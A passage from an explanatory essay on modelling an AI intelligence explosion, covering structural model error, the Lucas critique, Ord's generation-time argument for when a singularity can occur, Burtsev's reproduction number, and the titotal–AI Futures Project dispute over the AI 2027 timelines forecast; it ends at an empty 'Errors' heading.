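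Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, define a structural error as a difference between the model's dynamics and those of the real system, and point out that no choice of parameter values can repair it. They illustrate this with an imaginary fish pond. An apprentice forecaster believes that if the pond is a fraction $x_t$ full this week, then next week it will be

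$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1-x_t)$$

full. The true law is so similar that his forecast for the following week is never off by more than 0.005. Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting populations close to the true one and ran them all forward under both laws. After four weeks the two sets of results still overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped at all, and the apprentice gave high probabilities to things that didn't happen.

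They call this the hawkmoth effect, and its importance is disputed. *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (Frigg and Smith, 2022) reports that the philosopher Eric Winsberg and various co-authors have dismissed the argument as unfounded in at least four publications, and replies that their criticisms fail. The outcome of this dispute matters little for growth models because the basic growth equation, unlike the fish equation, is not chaotic. In the fish equation, two almost identical starting populations soon end up far apart.

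A growth model can omit a term whose effect is too small to detect in the data but becomes decisive later. Suppose the basic equation has an exponent of 1.1 and initial growth of 100 per cent a year, but efficiency really has a ceiling at 1,000 times its current level, so that the true equation is $\dot{A} = A^{1.1}(1 - A/1000)$.

| Years from now | Efficiency without a ceiling | Efficiency with a ceiling |
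|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 35 | 34 |
| 5 | 1,024 | about 480 |
| 6 | about 9,500 | about 870 |
| 10 | infinite | 1,000 |

Real measurements are noisy, so a forecaster with three years of data could not tell which equation was right. A Monte Carlo simulation would not help either, because the equation $\dot{A} = kA^r$ never levels off for any positive $k$ and any $r$, so no number of runs with random values would show the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden did include a ceiling, but only because they had thought of it beforehand. Thompson and Smith add that it is easy to assign probabilities to the possible values of a number, but nobody knows how to assign them to all possible equations.

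### Detail and precision

Thompson and Smith warn that adding what a model leaves out can make it less accurate, because small changes interact and a complicated model is hard to fit to data. For instance, meteorologists could run today's weather models a year ahead, but the forecast would be less informative than a simple record of past temperatures at that time of year.

Meteorologists can learn how far to trust their models by checking thousands of forecasts against the weather. Nobody can do that for a question that comes up only once, such as whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which physicists calculated in advance. Thompson and Smith call such tasks "climate-like", and forecasting an intelligence explosion is clearly one of them. For these tasks, they want experts to state how far they trust the model. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did so in 2013.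 Its climate models gave a 90 per cent range for the global temperature in 2100, but the panel judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. Climate models rest on well-tested physics and still needed this large correction, so a growth model of AI presumably needs a larger one.

Thompson and Smith also think it makes no sense to use a misleading forecast merely because it is the best available; a model has to be good enough for the decision at hand. This is a stronger objection to basing policy on Lifland's "least bad" model than to publishing it, which is the choice Lifland was defending.

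Detail can also hide how much a model's results depend on the modeller's choices. The economist Robert Pindyck complained in 2013 that the models economists use to estimate the cost of climate change give an illusion of knowledge, because some inputs are close to arbitrary and have a huge effect on the answer. One is the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. A trillion dollars of damage in 100 years counts as about 370 billion today at a rate of 1 per cent, and as about 20 billion at 4 per cent. An economist who already favours or opposes strong action on the climate can pick a rate to match, perhaps without noticing.

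AI forecasters have similar freedom. A small change in the exponent can move the singularity by years, so a modeller who thinks the predicted date is absurdly early can lower the exponent. Readers of a published growth model can at least put in their own numbers, but they don't know how many versions the modeller tried first.

### Is it science?

The mathematician Sumpter (2013), in *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense*, goes further and denies that the subject belongs in serious scientific discussion. He imagines a Mesopotamian who sees the first wheeled chariot and predicts horseless vehicles, tracks that cover the planet and flying machines whose bombs can destroy cities. The neighbours call this nonsense. Although the predictions come true 5,000 years later, Sumpter sides with the neighbours, because the chariot was no evidence about flying machines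 or bombs. It did support the idea of a four-wheeled wagon, which somebody could build and test. Scientists make a model, test its predictions against data and revise it, and he thinks nobody can do this for an intelligence explosion.

His essay appeared as a guest post on the blog of another mathematician, Olle Häggström, who disagreed with it. Häggström (2013), in *No nonsense*, said he was agnostic about whether an explosion was likely, but argued that scientists routinely study claims they can't test directly. For example, nobody has tested whether a person can survive half an hour immersed in fuming nitric acid, but we know from chemistry and physiology that no one could. Climate scientists likewise derive long-range hypotheses from things they can test now, such as the greenhouse effect and the carbon cycle. He admitted that climate science is incomparably better founded than the study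 of an intelligence explosion.

Häggström also took Sumpter to be arguing that an explosion is very improbable because it is so much harder to achieve than, say, a robot that stays upright in a gust of wind. But a much harder task need not be much less probable. For example, Häggström had finished the Gothenburg half marathon in all 16 of his attempts, so he put his chance of finishing the next one at about 0.97, only slightly below the 0.995 he gave for getting through the first 500 metres.

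In the comments, Sumpter replied that he had never called an explosion unlikely. He objected that he could write down many plausible models, some with an explosion and some without, but had no data to set their parameters. He pointed out that Darwin sailed round the world for five years and talked to farmers about breeding before he sketched his tree of life. Häggström suggested that they disagreed about how much deduction scientists may do for a given amount of data, and that he would allow more because the future of humanity might be at stake.

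High stakes are a reason to do the research, but they don't make its conclusions more certain. Sumpter's complaint is somewhat weaker than it was in 2013, because researchers now measure how fast algorithms improve, the length of tasks AI systems can complete and how much AI speeds up programmers. But any forecast of an explosion still has to extrapolate from measurements of human research to AI.

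### The Lucas critique

Economists saw that sort of inference fail badly in the 1970s. They had found that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, a relation called the Phillips curve. But they had observed it while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Federal Reserve let inflation rise to push unemployment down further, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the relation shifted. In what is now called the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relation measured under one policy may fail under another, unless it reflects something deeper that the policy doesn't change.

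Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart showed Moore's law continuing at the same pace even after a 1,000-dollar computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence was what would keep Moore's law going. Yudkowsky objected that the pace had always depended on the speed of human engineers. Researchers who thought a million times faster would get through a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be odd if they still took 18 months to produce the next generation of chips. If the researchers run on the chips they design, then by a naive calculation, computing speed would double after 18 months, then after 9 more, then after 4.5, and reach infinity after 36 months in total. Yudkowsky did not believe those figures, but he expected progress to be much faster than the old trend.

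The critique undermines some reassuring forecasts. Forecasts that AI will keep improving at today's percentage rate rely on a trend set mostly by human researchers. Thorstad relies on a similar trend when he argues from the history of drugs and chips, which shows what happens when companies hire more people. Yudkowsky quoted a saying among software developers that nine women can't have a baby in one month, and expected larger gains from faster or better minds than from more of them.

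Alarming forecasts have the same weakness. A forecaster who infers an explosion because the returns to research are above 1 is relying on returns measured on human researchers, including the figure of 5 for chips. A million copies of one AI system might share blind spots and duplicate one another's work far more than a million people would, which would lower $\lambda$. An extrapolated time-horizon trend could also speed up or slow down once AI does the research behind it.

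Yudkowsky's remedy was to model the causes underneath the trends, such as how hard each improvement is and how much a faster mind helps. Economists had responded to Lucas similarly, with models built from the decisions of households and firms, and many central banks adopted them. Thompson and Smith point out that these models left out the financial sector, which may well have made a banking collapse like that of 2007–08 impossible in the models. Hanson had raised a related objection with Yudkowsky, that new abstractions are easy to invent, so people should first show that they work on familiar problems. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. A forecaster therefore has to choose between extrapolating well-measured trends that may not last and modelling deeper causes that nobody has measured well.

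### How far to spread the odds

Anyone persuaded by these doubts about modelling should accept a wider range of outcomes. If a growth model gives an 80 per cent chance that AI will take over AI research between 2028 and 2035, distrust of the model is a reason to put more than 20 per cent outside those years, with some of the extra probability before 2028 and some after 2035. It is not a reason to settle on a late date. Someone who rejects the model but is confident that AI won't take over AI research before 2060 must be relying on another model, and the Lucas critique may apply to that one too.

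Much the same holds for whether an explosion happens at all. A forecaster who distrusts a growth model falls back on whatever other evidence there is. That usually means a lower probability if the model's estimate is 95 per cent, and a higher one if it is 2 per cent.

Thorstad does offer other evidence, so his argument can lower the probability of an explosion in a way that general distrust of models can't. His criticisms of Chalmers and Bostrom largely show that advocates have not met their burden of proof. But near the start he draws a much stronger conclusion, that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". To support that, he would have to show that growth in AI will slow down early enough, and the history of chips does not show this. Sumpter, who called the whole subject nonsense, was more careful on this point, saying he did not know whether an explosion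 would happen.

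## How the choice of equation decides whether growth explodes

A structural error can do the most damage to the boldest prediction of the basic growth equation, the date on which AI would become infinitely capable. That date follows from $\dot{A} = kA^r$ in a few steps. When capability is at $A$, it rises by $kA^r$ a year, so a small further gain $dA$ takes $dA/(kA^r)$ years. If $r$ is above 1, adding up the time for every gain from the present level $A_0$ to infinity gives

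$$t^{*} = \int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{kA^{r}} = \frac{A_0^{1-r}}{k(r-1)}$$

If $r$ is 1 or less, the total has no limit and there is no singularity. The table uses $A_0 = 1$ and $k = 1$ per year, so growth starts at 100 per cent a year in every row.

| Exponent $r$ | Years to a thousandfold gain | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | Never |
| 1 | 6.9 | Never |
| 1.05 | 5.8 | 20 |
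| 1.2 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |

The exponent affects the date of the singularity much more than it affects the time to a thousandfold gain.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

All of these results assume that the rate of improvement depends on a power of $A$. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the research organisation Forethought published in August 2026, Ord asks what happens without that assumption. He replaces $kA^r$ with an unspecified function $f(A)$, and the same addition gives

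$$t^{*} = \int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

As long as $f(A)$ stays positive, there is a singularity exactly when this integral is finite. With powers of $A$, growth that is faster than exponential always passes the test. With other functions it may not, and Ord's main counterexample is

$$\dot{A} = A\log A$$

Here the percentage growth rate is $\log A$, which rises with $A$, so growth is superexponential. But the integral is infinite, so $A$ is finite on every date. The solution is $A(t) = A_0^{e^t}$, with time in years. Starting from 10, $A$ reaches about 520 after one year, 24 million after two and $10^{20}$ after three.

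An equation like this could describe real research if each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as their number, $A$, grows, because they pick up one another's ideas. If each researcher's output is proportional to $\log A$, total output is proportional to $A \log A$. Ord later found that Kurzweil had proposed the same equation for much the same reason and had thought it more plausible than equations that lead to infinity. Ord considers it a narrow possibility as long as improvement is continuous, because duplicated effort or harder problems could easily slow growth below this rate.

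The counterexample matters more for what forecasters can learn from data. Growth at the rate $A\log A$ has no singularity, while growth at the rate $A^{1.001}$ does. Yet $A\log A$ is larger until $A$ reaches about $10^{3960}$, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. So the equation without a singularity gives faster growth over any range anyone could measure. Whether an equation has a singularity depends on values of $A$ that no real system will reach.

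Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from measurements over a limited range without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. He gives the example of a capability measure $A$ that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. A forecaster who assumes a power law would infer a singularity. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, $A$ grows roughly as $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months, and never becomes infinite. He still counts a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion.

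### Generation time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy an AI system before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and he shows that a singularity depends far more on generation time than on the size of each improvement.

Suppose that every generation takes six months, and that each adds the square of the current capability:

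$$A_{n+1} = A_n + A_n^2$$

Capability starts at 1 and rises with each six-month generation to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and then about 10 trillion after three years. A continuous equation with the same rate, $A^2$ per six months, reaches infinity after six months, when the model with separate generations has only reached 2. With separate generations, capability never becomes infinite, even if the gains are far larger, because only 20 generations fit into ten years and each adds a finite amount.

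Now suppose that each generation takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's calculation about chips. If the first takes 6 months, the total is

$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \dots = 12 \text{ months}$$

Infinitely many generations finish within a year, so capability passes every finite level before the year is over, even if each generation adds only 1 to $A$. But the schedule is very demanding, because the tenth generation has to take less than nine hours and the twentieth about 30 seconds, including all design, training and testing.

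Infinitely many generations fit into a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the generations take 6, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 months and so on (6 divided by the number of the generation), the total eventually exceeds any limit, so only a finite number fit into any period. About 12,000 fit into five years.

Ord summarises this in a theorem. There is a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without bound. He calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzle about completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. If the generation times shrink too slowly for their total to be finite, there is no singularity even when each generation multiplies $A$ by $2^A$.

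Forecasters more often track doubling times. In the model behind *AI 2027*, for example, each doubling of the time horizon could take less time than the last. But doubling times can shrink either because each generation brings a larger gain or because generations get shorter. In the example with six-month generations, the doubling time falls towards zero without producing a singularity.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar result from Jones's equation. They assume that an improvement enlarges the research workforce only after a fixed delay, but makes further discoveries harder immediately. They prove that any fixed delay removes the singularity, no matter how short the delay or how high the returns to research. Growth is still extremely fast. With a delay of three months and returns of about 1.39, the logarithm of $A$ doubles about every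 6.4 months, so the number of digits in $A$ roughly doubles twice a year. The proof doesn't cover a system in which some of the feedback is instantaneous.

### How short a generation can get

A singularity therefore requires a generation time that can fall almost to nothing, which Ord thinks is very unlikely. The loops through which AI can improve AI take very different lengths of time. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, while designing a better way to train an AI system takes months. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold, the software around it that gives it tools, in seconds. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives a similar order, with the shortest lags in software and the longest in chip production, where companies must build new factories.

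The very short loops, which are the obvious route to a singularity, each change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Ord expects that an AI system that keeps redesigning its own scaffold will make some gains and then stop improving, because the underlying system stays the same. AI may shorten the longer loops by a large factor, but he expects each to have some minimum duration.

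If generation time has a minimum, an explosion could go through several phases. Suppose that each generation makes AI 50 per cent better, and that the generation time falls from 12 months to 1 month and then stays there. At first, AI improves by 50 per cent a year. While the generations get shorter, growth is superexponential. Once they reach one month, growth becomes exponential again, but at about 130-fold a year. Later, as AI approaches some upper limit on its capability, growth levels off. An equation with a singularity might fit the superexponential phase well but fail once generation time stops falling, long before AI gets near that limit.

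Ord doesn't quantify the likelihood of singular growth, but he thinks it is harder to achieve than the economic models suggest. If each generation's gain rises more than in proportion to capability, he expects superexponential growth without a singularity by default. He doesn't find this reassuring, because AI research could become dangerously fast even if the shape of the growth curve didn't change. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least give forecasters data on the quantity that matters most for a singularity.

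This argument seems sound as far as it goes. Its weakest part is the claim about the floor, which rests on an engineering judgement. But Ord's conclusion would hold even if the floor were a day or an hour, because a singularity requires generation times with no floor.

### Gain, delay and difficulty

Without a singularity, progress could still feed on itself or fade out, and a forecaster needs some other way to tell which. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a number for this purpose. He separates how much better AI raises the productivity of later research (gain), how long the effect takes to arrive (delay), and how quickly further progress gets harder (difficulty). The number compares gain with difficulty:

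$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is the gain that AI could bring if nothing hindered it, $\chi$ is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, integration and deployment, and $\sigma$ measures how fast research gets harder as capability rises. Burtsev calls $\mathcal{R}$ a reproduction number, as in epidemiology. A small extra improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, and its effect dies away if $\mathcal{R}$ is below 1, as with the neutrons in Fermi's reactor.

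When gain and difficulty are constant, $\mathcal{R}$ equals $\lambda/\beta$, the returns to research in Jones's equation. Burtsev's version is more general because it allows gain and difficulty to change as AI improves.

The delay limits how fast improvements build on themselves, but it doesn't determine whether they do, because it does not appear in $\mathcal{R}$. With a delay of $\tau$ years, an advantage can grow at a continuous rate of at most $(\ln \mathcal{R})/\tau$ a year, no matter how many researchers or chips a company adds. If $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the advantage grows at most 2.25-fold a year. With a delay of one month, the limit is about 130-fold. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so even the slower case means superexponential growth in efficiency. Li and colleagues derive the same expression for their delayed version of Jones's equation.

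Burtsev also assumes that any one approach to AI has a frontier, and that progress gets harder without limit as AI nears it. So $\mathcal{R}$ eventually drops below 1, which ends the self-amplifying period unless a breakthrough moves the frontier. He simulates this with a six-month delay. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with broad human-level competence, halfway to the frontier and superintelligence four-fifths of the way.

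| Gain $a$ | $\mathcal{R}$ at the start | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Burtsev picked the gains to show different kinds of behaviour, not to make forecasts, and set the first row so that AGI arrives in 2050, near the middle of recent expert surveys. Every row uses the same equation and the same frontier, and none contains a singularity, but the interval between AGI and superintelligence shrinks from 72 years to less than six months across the rows. Even with a gain of 0.5, where $\mathcal{R}$ never passes 1, superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than with no feedback.

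The result also depends on whether the equation describes one laboratory or the whole industry. Suppose each of two laboratories has an $\mathcal{R}$ of 0.8 on its own and gains another 0.3 from the other's improvements. Together they have an $\mathcal{R}$ of 1.1, so progress can feed on itself across the industry even though it would fade in either laboratory alone. A forecaster who measured only one laboratory could therefore wrongly predict that progress will fade.

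### What survives a change of equation

People who build growth models can reply, as Ord does, that nobody expects progress to become infinite and that the equation only has to fit over a limited range. According to Li and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* treats infinite progress as the point where the equation breaks down. Physicists also use equations with singularities, and they take a singularity as a sign that some other process must take over before it is reached.

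For a few measures, an infinite value wouldn't be strange. An AI system's average time between failures becomes infinite if it stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, which only means that its success rate has reached 100 per cent. Ord says METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the sort of tasks in METR's collection, but such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

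The reply defends the equation well but the singularity date poorly. The date includes the time taken by gains far beyond the range in which anyone expects the equation to hold. With an exponent of 1.05, the singularity is 20 years away, but 14 of those years come after a thousandfold gain. Someone who trusts the equation only up to that gain can use it to forecast only the next six years. The 1960 equation that predicted an infinite world population had also fitted a long stretch of the past.

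Even if the equation were right, small differences in the inputs would change the predicted date of the singularity. Li and colleagues take an exponent of 1.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. If the doubling time describes how long AI would take to double at its current rate of improvement, the singularity comes after 16.65 months. If it describes how long the next doubling will actually take, the singularity comes after 19 months. Chance also affects the date. If progress consists of many small ideas that each improve AI by 1 per cent, 90 per cent of their simulated dates fall between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each idea doubles capability, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. They also show that if the exponent could lie arbitrarily close to 1, the average waiting time is infinite, even when a singularity is certain.

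Predictions of large but finite growth can depend much less on the choice of equation. The next table compares three equations that all start with growth of 100 per cent a year. The first is the basic equation with an exponent of 1.1. The second is $\dot{A} = A(1 + 0.1\log A)$, which has the same exponent at the start but no singularity. The third is the basic equation again, except that the growth rate changes only once every six months, when a new generation of AI starts work.

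| Years from now | Basic equation | Logarithmic equation | Six-month generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 35 | 33 | 31 |
| 5 | 1,024 | about 660 | about 750 |
| 8 | about 9.8 million | about 210,000 | about 1.9 million |
| 10 | infinite | about 29 million | about 870 billion |

All three equations reach a thousandfold gain between 5 and 5.3 years from now, but they give completely different results for year 10. A forecaster therefore needs to know which equation is right to predict a singularity in ten years, but not to predict a thousandfold gain in about five.

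This agreement depends on an assumption all three equations share, that returns stay high throughout the range. If efficiency had a ceiling at 100 times its present level, the thousandfold gain would never happen. If the exponent fell from 1.1 to 0.5 after the first tenfold gain, the thousandfold gain would take about 16 years instead of 5. A forecast of finite growth therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish, but only between today's level and the forecast level. Researchers can gather evidence about at least the early part of that range.

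## The dispute over the AI 2027 timelines model

The forecast behind *AI 2027* used a superexponential curve, and the dispute over it is the best-documented case of a critic examining a detailed growth model part by part. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic published the forecast in April 2025 with FutureSearch, a forecasting company. In June, titotal, a computational physicist who had read the code as well as the write-up, criticized the forecast's equations, evidence and presentation in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied first in a comment and then at length in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025).

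The forecast covers only the first step of the scenario, the arrival of a "superhuman coder". Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define this as an AI system that does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5 per cent of its computing power. The system doesn't have to decide which experiments are worth running.

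### Two routes to a superhuman coder

The first method, time-horizon extension, extrapolates METR's measure. Lifland and Jurkovic used the horizon at an 80 per cent success rate, which was 15 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They assumed this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's figures of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months for 2024 onwards.

Each of them then guessed what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of human working time, and Lifland chose ten years. Lifland thought six months would be enough if the tasks were real work and the humans were top experts, but METR's tasks are tidier and its human testers less expert, so he chose a longer horizon. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog later reached the same figure by supposing that an engineer spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software.

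The forecasters were also unsure about the shape of the trend. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance that each doubling would take as long as the one before, 45 per cent that each would take 10 per cent less time, and 10 per cent that each would take 10 per cent longer. Jurkovic's figures were 50, 40 and 10. Finally, they added about four months for making the system fast and cheap, and subtracted about one month because companies have better systems in-house than they have released.

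The second method, benchmarks and gaps, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, and then how much more progress would be needed to reach a superhuman coder. Lifland's median estimates for these gaps were 18 months to reach month-long tasks, 3 months to handle large codebases, 6 to work without ready-made tests and detailed instructions, 1.4 to manage several connected projects, 1.7 to learn a company's specialised work, 6.9 to become fast and cheap, and 5.5 for anything he had overlooked. He trusted this method more because it accounted for the gaps explicitly.

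Both methods estimate how many months of progress at the 2024 pace remain before a superhuman coder, then shorten that time to account for AI speeding up research. In Lifland's median estimate, AI would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast by the time superhuman coders arrived. The forecasters attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to growth in computing power, which AI would not speed up, so overall progress would be 4.75 times as fast. A Monte Carlo simulation then produced the spread of dates. The table gives the median year for a superhuman coder, with an 80 per cent interval in brackets.

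| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026–after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |

The last row adds the forecasters' judgement about things neither method covers, such as geopolitics. FutureSearch's forecasters used the same framework and got a much later date. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* partly explains their date by arguing that even on a narrow project, a team of AI agents has to work out which approach to try first, who does what, and how to combine the results.

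The scenario's date of 2027 was therefore nobody's overall median. Lifland told AXRP that the authors had tried to choose the main events and timing they thought most likely. The most likely year can be well before the median if the distribution has a long tail of late dates, as this one did.

### Shrinking doublings

The assumption that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time looks mild, but it puts an infinite time horizon less than four years away. If the first doubling takes $T$ months and each later one takes a fraction $d$ of the time of the one before, then $n$ doublings take

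$$T + Td + Td^2 + \dots + Td^{\,n-1} = T\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}$$

months. With $T = 4.5$ and $d = 0.9$, the total approaches 45 months however many doublings there are.

| Doublings | Time horizon, starting from 15 minutes | Months, steady doublings | Months, shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 256 hours, or about a month and a half of work | 45 | 29.3 |
| 20 | about 130 years of work | 90 | 39.5 |
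| 30 | about 134,000 years of work | 135 | 43.1 |
| Infinitely many | infinite | never | 45 |

This is hyperbolic growth, with an exponent of about 1.15 in the basic growth equation. titotal turned the verbal rule into a formula for the horizon on any date and used it to calculate the horizon in 2030. The result was a complex number with a negative real part, because 2030 is after the singularity.

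The 45 months depend on $T$ and $d$ alone. The present time horizon does not appear in the limit, and neither does the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. A Reddit user showed how odd this is by changing the starting horizon in the published code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The median did move, to 2035, presumably because the runs with steady doublings now had 36 more of them to get through. Leaving out AI's effect on research and the smaller adjustments, the calculation goes like this:

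| Start and target | Months, steady doublings | Months, shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to Jurkovic's month and a half | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes to Lifland's ten years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds to Jurkovic's month and a half | 206 | 44.6 |
| 15 nanoseconds to Lifland's ten years | 234 | 44.8 |

Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but it takes only eight months more to reach when each doubling is faster than the last. This helps explain why both got a median of 2027 despite disagreeing so much about the target.

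The AI Futures Project replied that the nanosecond test lowers the starting horizon but wrongly leaves the doubling time unchanged. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, an AI system with a much shorter horizon should also have a much longer doubling time. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, for instance, the first doubling would take about 16 years and the singularity would be about 163 years away.

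Zvi Mowshowitz gave a related explanation in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. The forecasters had chosen their probabilities for AI that could already do tasks lasting several minutes, and he thought the superexponential effects shouldn't start before that point. He still thought the test was good, because a modeller who finds an absurd result can work out what caused it.

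The reply answers the nanosecond test, but the date still depends on two numbers that nobody knows well. With Lifland and Jurkovic's own range for the first doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, the singularity is 25 to 90 months away. The 10 per cent matters just as much. If it is changed to 5 per cent, the singularity is 90 months away, and at 20 per cent it is 22.5 months away.

The original simulation varied the first doubling time from run to run but kept the 10 per cent fixed, which titotal considered a serious omission. Lifland let it vary in a May 2025 update, and the median moved by only about a month. The number could still matter, because the range of results can widen without moving the median. titotal also wanted the starting horizon to vary. The AI Futures Project thought this reasonable but unlikely to matter much. The arithmetic supports this view, since halving the starting horizon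 delays a steady trend by only one doubling, or 4.5 months.

### The critical assumption

The critical assumption in the first method is that each doubling takes less time than the last, and titotal thought the forecasters had hardly defended it. One of their arguments was that METR's trend had recently sped up, but titotal answered that the speed-up could be temporary, or a move to a faster but steady pace. The AI Futures Project agreed that the recent data were weak evidence and said it relied more on two conceptual arguments.

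The first is that long tasks resemble one another more than short ones do. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly take better planning, and more skill at dividing up work and noticing mistakes, which are useful in almost any long project. titotal doubted this, because an amateur can often finish a week's job by following tutorials, while a year's job may need someone with years of experience. AI systems also learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks. Zvi sided with the forecasters. He argued that a person who can work reliably for a year has solved most of the difficulty of working for ten, and that what remains is largely ageing and changing priorities, which needn't affect an AI.

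In a later comment, titotal pointed out that with the median inputs, the horizon on this curve would rise from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. The model counts AI's help with research separately, so ordinary research at its earlier pace would have to produce this gain. It is hard to see how researchers could do this in five weeks, unless an AI that can manage 1,000-year tasks already has nearly everything it needs for longer ones.

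The second argument comes from METR's researchers. If an AI succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time on every task human experts can do, its 80 per cent time horizon is infinite by definition. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so the trend must at some stage grow faster than exponentially. The original forecast mentioned this argument without endorsing it. titotal found infinite horizons unreasonable, since a human with unlimited time could accomplish almost anything.

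By December the AI Futures Project had accepted the argument. It stressed that the horizon measures AI relative to humans, not on an absolute scale of difficulty. Lifland imagined a human coder sped up 100-fold, who could make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If the attempts are independent and the coder can recognise a success, a 1.6 per cent chance on each attempt gives an 80 per cent chance of succeeding overall. An AI much better than any human could similarly reach 80 per cent at every task length, which would make its horizon infinite, although Lifland thought a very long but finite horizon was also possible.

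This argument supports faster growth eventually, but a superhuman coder needs only a finite horizon, and the trend could stay close to exponential until AI had passed that horizon. The AI Futures Project accepted that such a late change was conceivable, though it expected the acceleration to show earlier. Lifland also tested his intuitions by estimating how hard various doublings would be before working out what $d$ his estimates implied. He got about 0.93 when he compared tasks of hours with tasks of weeks, and about 0.7 when he compared weeks with years. If he is right, the original curve bent too sharply at short horizons and not sharply enough at long ones.

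The data could not determine which growth curve was right. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted about equally well. One was the forecasters' superexponential curve, in which each doubling took 8.4 per cent less time than the last, and it reached infinity before 2030. The other also grew faster than exponentially, but its horizon in 2030 was only a few months. Zvi agreed that curves that look alike today can later diverge widely, and thought that forecasters were, if anything, understating the uncertainty. But he noted that even simple best fits to the past give a range of dates for superhuman coders that prominently includes 2028 and 2029. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, and noted when each reached the two forecasters' targets.

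| Story behind the curve | Reaches Jurkovic's target | Reaches Lifland's target |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings shrink by 20 per cent each | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| Doublings shrink by 10 per cent, and AI speeds up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–25 continues steadily | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently, as in the second fitted curve | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
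| Progress levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of them. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and agreed with it, but didn't think it a reason to stop forecasting. Lifland also found titotal's gently accelerating curve less plausible than his own. Zvi replied that forecasters already knew how many different curves fit METR's results, and that they were drawing on much more than those data points.

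Because such different curves fit the same points, Lifland based his 45 per cent probability that doubling times would shrink on his judgement of the conceptual arguments. After the exchange he thought the figure should have been higher, while titotal still saw no good reason for it. In a reply quoted by Zvi, Lifland said that someone who firmly rejects shrinking doubling times but accepts the rest of the updated model should still put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 above 10 per cent.

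### Errors

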